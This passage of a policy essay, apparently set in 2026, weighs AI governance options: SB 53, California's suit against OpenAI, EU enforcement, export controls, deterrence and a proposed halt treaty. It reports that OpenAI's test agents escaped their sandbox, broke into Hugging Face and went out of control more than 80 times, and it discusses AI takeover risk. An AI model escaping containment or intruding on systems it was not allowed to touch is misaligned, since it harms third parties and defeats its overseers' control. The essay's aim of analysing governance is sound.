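These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* explains that a risk counts as catastrophic if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or damage property worth over $1 billion. According to the National Law Review, developers must explain in the framework how they secure the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models and govern their own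 use of their models. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against employees who report risks.

SB 53 sets no standard that a model has to meet. An analysis for the California Assembly called it "a very light-touch approach". Each company writes its own framework and faces a penalty for breaking it. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than an hour. Unless the state can count many violations, or the publicity hurts the company, it could profit from breaking the law even if it were certain to be caught.

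The Hugging Face attack exposed a larger gap in the law, which did not require OpenAI to tell California that its agents had broken into another company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

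The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is also starting to look too high. Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that. The company still has to publish a framework if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but it only has to publish a report with a release if the model being released is above it.

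In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The accusation was possible because OpenAI had published a framework that outsiders could compare with its behaviour. Even a weakly enforced disclosure law gives journalists, employees and courts published commitments to hold a company to.

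California may go much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists recommendations for state standards, mandatory outside testing during training and before release, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap AI systems' work on designing their own successors, the kind of speed limit developers say they can't adopt alone.

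None of this is law yet. California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, so one passed in 2027 would apply from 2028 (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Anything faster needs a two-thirds vote, a budget bill, an executive order or emergency powers. The US Justice Department also has a task force that targets California's AI laws, among others.

### The suit against OpenAI

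California used its existing laws instead of waiting for a better AI law. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which don't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

The California Department of Justice argues in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without adequate safeguards in an environment they could escape from. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and failed to follow its own policies. OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

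The state also accuses OpenAI of obstruction. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint, as quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), says the state's subpoenas yielded "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court had ruled on any of these allegations by early December.

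The suit could change developers' incentives more than SB 53 has. A developer acting alone spends on safety only up to the share of the prevented loss that it would have borne itself, and the state wants to increase that share. The state argues that businesses and governments shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. An injunction could also cover research on models that OpenAI never sells, the kind of research in which the July attack began.

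Four days earlier, four non-profit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). If courts accept such cases, private groups will be able to enforce the law when a government lacks the will to. But litigation is slow compared with the AI race. California filed its complaint four months after the attack, and by then OpenAI had already released its next model, GPT-6 Astra.

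### The European rules and how far they reach

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it is based. These companies must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most capable models must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

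These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

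The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such requests are an early stage of enforcement, well short of a fine or a ban.

Foreign developers can apply European rules only to their European customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns 20 in Europe, and that following the rules for all its customers would cost 8. Following them only for Europeans would cost 3, plus 7 to maintain a separate version. The developer will follow them worldwide, because 8 is less than 10. If maintaining a separate version costs only 2, the total falls to 5, and the developer will follow the rules only for Europeans. If following the rules costs more than 20 either way, perhaps because they delay a release, it will leave the European market.

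A government's rules about training and testing are more likely to have effects abroad than its rules about the finished product. A company can easily add a label or a filter only in Europe, but training a second model for Europe is very expensive. And if a test finds that a model has a dangerous ability, that finding applies wherever the model is sold.

There is little evidence that the rules spread, and some evidence that they don't. GovAI, a research organisation, reported in June 2026 that companies had sometimes delayed or withheld new models in the EU and Britain. When the EU published a voluntary code of practice for following the Act in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. SB 53 has so far spread mainly because other states have imitated it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the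 laws New York and Illinois have since enacted.

A government also has little leverage from controlling access to its market when a developer isn't selling. A company that kept its most capable system for its own research would lose much less by being shut out of Europe, and so would a state-backed project in another country.

Both sets of rules need officials who can tell whether a company's account of its model is true. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage the risks while government bodies check what they report, and calls on California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. Europe has a similar problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before it gained its powers. Brando Benifei, a lead European Parliament negotiator on the Act, complained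 that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend building this capacity before anyone agrees what the rules should be. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, so developers in a race would have less reason to resist. Their proposals include legal definitions that officials can update quickly, which would help when a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations goes out of date.

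### How a weak rule can lower safety

Governments can also do harm by regulating the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. The developer makes the system safe to some level, and the specialist then raises that level. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue.

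In the simplest version, revenue is rβ₁, the developer's share of it is δ, and the cost of safety work rises with its square:

Developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

If r = 4, revenue is split equally, and c₀ = c₁ = 1, each company gains 2 from every unit of safety. Each therefore adds safety until its marginal cost reaches 2, which happens at one unit. The product's safety level is then 2, and each company earns 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

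Now suppose that a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to bring the product to a safety level of at least 1.6, which is below its current level of 2. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 1.6 even if the developer does nothing, so the developer stops investing and earns 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, which is more than before. Safety falls from 2 to 1.6, and the specialist provides all of it.

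A stronger rule that binds both companies has the opposite effect:

| Rule | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.20 | 0.64 |
| Developer must reach 1.2, specialist 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

Both companies earn more under the last rule than with no rule. Each unit of safety brings in 4 of revenue, but the company that pays for it receives only 2, so both had been investing too little. The rule lets each invest more, knowing that the other will too. Laufer and colleagues show that backfiring occurs under a wide range of conditions, and that rules for both companies can improve performance as well as safety.

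These examples use a fixed split of revenue, whereas in the full model the companies negotiate it after learning the rules. The model has only one general-purpose developer, so it leaves out racing, and it assumes that customers pay for safety and that everyone obeys the law. It still gives a good reason not to regulate only the uses of AI, which developers of general-purpose models might well prefer. SB 53 and the EU's general-purpose rules avoid this mistake because they apply to the developers. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now it regulates developers more heavily than specialists.

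### Buying time with export controls

A government has little influence over how careful another country's developers are, but it may be able to delay them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The policy has fluctuated, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

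If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a rival with 1/k as much of it is behind by

6 × log₂(k) months

A rival with half the computing power is six months behind, and one with a quarter is a year behind. These figures assume that computing power is all that matters. In practice a rival can smuggle chips, rent them abroad, invent better algorithms or copy the leader's work.

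Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Later estimates of how far open-weight models lag give a rough idea of the gap at the end of the year, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. These estimates range from about three to ten months, depending on the test. After four years of export controls, there is no clear sign that the gap is growing, though it might have been smaller without them.

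A longer lead can give a company time for safety work. With a lead of seven months, a company could spend four months on testing and still finish three months ahead. In the extreme case that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, with enmity at 0.9, doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster from two thirds to one third.

This lead is measured between countries, but individual companies decide whether to slow down. If the leading American developer is seven months ahead of China but only one month ahead of another American developer, it can spend just one month on safety without losing first place. Export controls don't remove this domestic competition, so to use the other six months, the government would also have to impose a common rule on American developers, as in Greenblatt's Plan B. A government that uses export controls without such a rule may speed up the race between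 its own companies, which would have more chips available.

The people who want a lead may not want to use it for safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that the Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. They also think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that American policy should avoid provoking it into doing so. If they are right, controls meant to delay China could push it into racing by convincing its government that the United States is trying to hold the country down.

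Export controls also require the United States to get help from other governments, because the most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan and the machines that make them from the Netherlands. It also needs customs officers who can find smuggled chips. Governments have long experience of organising this kind of work, though it takes a lot of effort.

### Protecting model weights

A rival can quickly close the gap with a leading developer by stealing its model's weights. A 2024 RAND Corporation report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security, the highest of which was meant to withstand the best-resourced state hackers. RAND did not think any company could reach that level at the time, and expected that doing so would take years and help from intelligence agencies.

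Governments can provide some of this help without regulating anyone. Winter and Bullock propose voluntary standards for physical and computer security throughout the supply chain. But security slows a company's research by restricting how staff move data and models, so a developer in a close race may ignore a voluntary standard. SB 53 requires companies to say how they protect their model weights but doesn't set a minimum level of security.

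Even perfect security would not stop copying, because a competitor can send a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company can make such copying harder by checking who its customers are, but can't prevent it entirely while selling the model to the public.

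Protecting weights also keeps dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, and a foreign government has much less reason to object to it than to a ban on selling it chips. Of the measures that lengthen a lead, it is the most clearly worthwhile if the lead is never used to improve safety.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher kind of restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their argument has four steps:

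1. A state that builds superintelligence first might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it. Its rivals can't accept either outcome.
2. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded.
3. Sabotage is fairly easy, because a leading AI project needs huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many employees.
4. Every state knows this, so none can safely race to the end.

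Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff in which the threat of sabotage by rivals deters each state from trying to dominate AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this standoff but need to work to keep it stable.

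For the threat to restrain anyone, four conditions have to hold:

- Visible progress: each state can tell roughly how close its rivals are.
- A clear threshold: each state knows which actions would provoke an attack.
- A credible threat: the attack would work, and the rival would really carry it out.
- Controlled escalation: a limited attack doesn't grow into a war.

Critics have attacked all four. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies who watch chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or mistake harmless work for a bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues also note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. David Abecassis of MIRI argued that the threshold would have to be early enough to give rivals time to act, since self-improving AI systems could advance very quickly.

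Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, doubted that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to strike first to stop a rival from acquiring a capability. That is closer to preventive war, which has a poor record. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding its weapons programme in secret.

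Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that intelligence agencies can do much more than count chips, because they can hack a company's messages and recruit its staff. They argued that a threshold can be vague at first and become clearer as states talk, and that fully automated AI research is a natural place to set it. In their view, deterrence only has to make a bid for dominance risky enough to be unattractive, not certain to fail, and the alternatives are worse.

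The reply on visibility is fairly convincing while thousands of people work on these projects, but the reply on credibility is weaker. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival's success would do a state 100 units of harm, and that retaliation for an attack would do it 20. If the attack is certain to work, it is worthwhile once the state thinks the rival has more than a 20% chance of succeeding. If the attack works only half the time, that chance must exceed 40%. A racing state could make a lot of progress before its rivals were that sure, and by then it might be too late to attack.

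The risk of war also depends on how much power the first state to build superintelligence would gain. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure protecting a rival's nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, the first state to build it would not dominate the others, and they would have less reason to risk a war to stop it. But a state that wrongly feared losing its nuclear weapons might still strike early in a crisis.

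Deterrence also conflicts with protecting a lead, because the security that keeps spies away from a model's weights hides the project's progress and makes the project harder to sabotage.

Of the measures one government can take, this one requires the most from institutions. It needs accurate intelligence, leaders who stay calm when that intelligence is ambiguous, and a way to reassure a rival quickly. It must also account for attacks that no government ordered. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face attack, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese developer instead, the American government would have needed to explain that it was an accident. Hugging Face shut the intrusion down several days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

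## Whether to work on coordination instead

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four futures, including a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. They think only one of the four futures is acceptable, and it needs far more coordination than the world has now. If they are right, people who plan for weak coordination are making a disaster slightly less likely when they could be working to prevent it.

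### The case for an off switch

Barnett and Scher rate how much of each kind of risk the four futures involve:

| Future | AI takeover | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| A US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

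Light regulation is roughly the present situation. Barnett and Scher don't expect it to last, because they think governments will step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies. They also doubt that the kind of defensive technology Buterin advocates can keep up, since biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

In a national project, the US government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control development everywhere else. The government would have to keep its lead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid a war, overcome any technical limits, avoid building misaligned systems, turn its lead into lasting control, and prevent a power grab at home. If each had an independent 80% chance of going right, the chance of all seven going right would be only 21%.

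Barnett and Scher's alternative has two steps. The first is to build an off switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for stopping dangerous AI development worldwide. The second is to use it to halt that development, possibly for decades, until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely. The off switch should be easier to negotiate than the halt, because people who disagree about when to stop can still agree that humanity should be able to. Barnett and Scher admit that the off switch would be difficult to build and isn't a complete strategy.

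In MIRI's later draft treaty, Scher and colleagues challenge the hope behind Plan C, that a careful company could use AI systems to do its alignment research. They argue that the first systems able to do this work may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and that building better ones increases the danger. The systems also have to be either aligned already or safe to use while misaligned, and Scher and colleagues think neither is likely. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

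### What a halt would require

Scher and colleagues' treaty would work only under demanding conditions:

- The United States and China both have to lead it. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.
- Governments have to restrict research as well as training. Besides its ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the treaty would require approval and monitoring above 10²² and prohibit research into better general-purpose algorithms.
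- The halt has to begin before anyone trains a system that is dangerous merely to run. After that, inspectors would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

Delay makes all this harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations in five years could match a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today.

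Governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed on which methods worked, strong controls on misuse were in place, and an internationally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully. Until then, the world would go without many benefits of AI, and the United States would give up its lead. An authoritarian government could also abuse the treaty's powers to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think the present course could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

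They believe that their treaty would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it, but that the political will for it did not exist. They therefore propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full agreement.

### False reassurance

Easy partial fixes could make a halt less likely if they convince politicians that the problem is under control, a political form of risk compensation. A senator who hears that outside auditors visit the AI companies has a reason to wait before voting for a limit. Partial fixes may also prevent the small, visible accidents that create demand for limits, while leaving the large danger in place.

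The White House Accord gives the worry some support. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, treated the matter as settled once the companies had signed it. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that he had already called the fears about AI a "panic". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes a related complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic's example draws other companies into both a race to superintelligence and a race to match its safety practices, and that those practices are still "woefully inadequate".

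But demand for limits continued after the accord. Two months later, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious bills, before Congress or in draft, that would each let the government block dangerous models.

Someone's estimate of the danger determines how much this worry should count. Let p be the chance of strong coordination, R₁ the risk of catastrophe with it and R₀ the risk without it. Then

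total risk = p × R₁ + (1 − p) × R₀

Greenblatt's later estimates of takeover risk are 19% under Plan A and 45% under Plan D. If p, the chance of coordination, is 20%, the total risk is 39.8%. A partial measure that lowers R₀ from 45% to 40% brings the total down to 35.8%. To cancel this gain, the measure would have to reduce the chance of coordination from 20% to about 1%. A better classifier or a new kind of audit seems very unlikely to do that.

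Suppose instead that racing leads to catastrophe 95% of the time and a halt lowers this to 10%. A measure that cuts the risk from racing to 90% does net harm if it reduces the chance of coordination by more than 5 points. Someone who holds this view can reasonably oppose measures that look obviously worthwhile to someone with Greenblatt's estimates.

### Karnofsky's playbook

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, has made the opposing case by distinguishing a plan from a playbook. People need a plan when they will fail by default and several unlikely things all have to go right. A playbook is a set of measures that each help a little if they work a little, even if people neglect all the others. Karnofsky prefers a playbook because the world has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety never grows and never has another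 surprising insight. The four main plays are:

- Alignment research. Modest progress could be enough if the first human-level systems turn out to be easy to align. A cheap method that also worked on far more capable systems could leave aligned systems greatly outnumbering misaligned ones.
- Standards and monitoring. Even a vague, voluntary standard makes carelessness embarrassing for a company. A successful one gives governments something to copy and enforce.
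- A careful AI company. It can fund safety work and show its rivals how to do things. With a lead of several months, it could also have its AI systems do a great deal of safety research.
- Information security. Imperfect protection might make stealing a model take months. Karnofsky doesn't expect security to be enough without the other measures.

Karnofsky calls helping AI companies the riskiest item on the list. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

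Barnett and Scher would reply that the world needs a plan because failure is the default. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, which political analysis will not settle.

So far, though, standards have developed in the direction Karnofsky hoped. He described a possible big success in which a few companies regulate themselves, specialist auditors appear, and governments then hire those people and copy their methods. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators. By December, the draft SAFE AI Act proposed to put government evaluators inside AI companies. The voluntary measure seems to have become a model for a law rather than a substitute for one.

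Some work is useful with or without a treaty. Protecting model weights slows thieves during a race and prevents them from evading a halt, so Barnett and Scher list it as a research question for both situations. The same is true of tests for dangerous capabilities and equipment for checking what chips are doing.

### The September calls and Amodei's proposals

Within nine hours on September 12, 2026, the heads of four leading American AI developers endorsed slower development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, then Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed with it, and then Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called its direction correct (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

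In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: companies would admit outside evaluators, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI, but now thinks researchers can learn enough from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

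By Amodei's own reasoning, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. Epoch AI estimated that lead at seven months on average, and Scher and colleagues reached a similar estimate. Getting the extra year or two therefore requires either Chinese cooperation or a much longer lead.

In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turns from companies to legislation. He recommends a law that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and a way to pace development as a whole. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

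Amodei still rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible. MIRI already believes something close to that about current methods, so the two could recommend opposite policies based on the same evidence.

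Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period, at most a quarter of what Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, links the gap to pressure from investors, who had been able to buy Anthropic's shares since earlier that month. If developing each new model took 150 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 9%, and a 75-day wait by at most 50%. The real effect would be smaller because the company could keep using its older models while it waited.

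Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, partly using the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he called it "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Of the voluntary slowdowns in 2026, this comes closest to the one in Plan C, though it followed a summer in which AI agents went rogue, and it took weeks rather than using up most of a lead.

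### Objections and obstacles

In September, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, their proposals were a bid for "regulatory capture", or rules an industry shapes for its own benefit. Anthropic's six-week delay partly meets that challenge. Sacks repeated the accusation after the November essay, arguing that large developers can absorb the fixed cost of compliance and that the rules wouldn't work for the many small, custom models businesses use.

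The point about fixed costs is correct. If complying costs $20 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of it, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it. A law can avoid this by exempting small developers from its heaviest duties, as California's SB 53 does. The drawback is that safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen note, also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

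*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harms they could afford to pay for, but a company can't lose more than it owns, so liability does much less to prevent a catastrophe.

Some supporters of regulation are suspicious of the companies too. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, criticises Trump for thinking no rules are needed but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that lawmakers and White House officials were coming to see AI executives as a political liability. Executives can therefore be poor advocates for a law even when they are right about the danger.

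In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, former US Treasury official Connor Martin describes OpenAI and Anthropic as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Martin adds that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, so a slowdown might hurt the whole economy. AI stocks fell after the September calls for restraint. Martin also writes that many people in the industry assume somebody will eventually build whatever is possible, which makes an indefinite pause seem impractical.

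### How likely stronger coordination looks

American law could change fairly soon. Of the three bills, Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let a federal testing centre limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, in effect letting the centre ban fully automated AI research. The bill is also the only one with sponsors from both parties. In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could order US developers to halt almost immediately.

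Most of the act's other provisions would start 18 months after signing, so if Trump signed it in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that the administration, which prefers light regulation, might also veto any bill.

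International progress is slower. In September, the United States and China took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, the kind of confidence-building measure Scher and colleagues would start with, but Trump rejected calls for closer cooperation soon afterwards. On November 23, Al Jazeera reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. His call isn't binding, and a framework could be anything from a statement of principles to a treaty with inspections.

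*AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario in which the US and China reach an agreement by 2029, describes in detail what success might look like. It relies on inspectors monitoring chips closely enough that researchers can keep publishing new algorithms, whereas Scher and colleagues would ban much of that research.

If takeover usually meant extinction, Greenblatt's 19% risk under Plan A would also fail MIRI's standard. Plan A can also succeed only if the world gets through the years before the agreement, when developers may still be racing. Even people who expect it to succeed therefore have a reason to want safety methods that require few resources, and better defences, now.

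A binding American rule within two years seems quite possible. An enforced agreement between the United States and China by 2029 looks much less likely, with a probability that is probably below 20%.

### Dividing the effort

A person choosing between the two kinds of work can compare them with the earlier formula. If both risks are in percent, raising the chance of coordination by one percentage point lowers the total risk by (R₀ − R₁)/100 percentage points. Lowering R₀, the risk without coordination, by one percentage point lowers the total by 1 − p points, because this work helps only if coordination fails.

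| Chance of coordination | Risk without it | Risk with it | Cut in the risk without coordination that is worth as much as one more point of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 19% | 0.3 points |
| 60% | 45% | 19% | 0.7 points |
| 20% | 95% | 10% | 1.1 points |
| 60% | 95% | 10% | 2.1 points |

With Greenblatt's figures and a 20% chance of coordination, partial measures are the better choice unless the same effort spent on coordination would raise the chance of an agreement by at least three percentage points for every point that partial measures would cut from the risk without an agreement. With the more pessimistic figures, a one-point rise in the chance of an agreement is worth about as much as a one-point cut in that risk. Greenblatt's figures may also overstate how much an agreement would achieve, which would favour partial measures further.

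A low chance of coordination isn't enough to justify giving up on it. Someone who thinks partial measures achieve nothing in a race should work on a halt even if it has a 5% chance, provided the work can raise that chance at all. To favour partial measures, someone has to believe both that these measures remove a real share of the danger and that one more researcher or campaigner would barely affect the politics. The first belief is more plausible if alignment is moderately hard, because methods that need little time or compute then have some chance of working.

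Few people will be certain enough of either view to put all their effort into one side. The first few people to draft a treaty or design an inspection device probably achieve more than the hundredth. Scher and colleagues want treaty text ready before leaders ask for it, because a crisis could create an opening that lasts only a few weeks. Work that helps with or without coordination, such as protecting model weights, makes the choice less necessary. Karnofsky thinks personal fit is a reasonable way for most individuals to decide. A security engineer who would make a poor lobbyist can do more good by securing models, even if treaties matter more overall.
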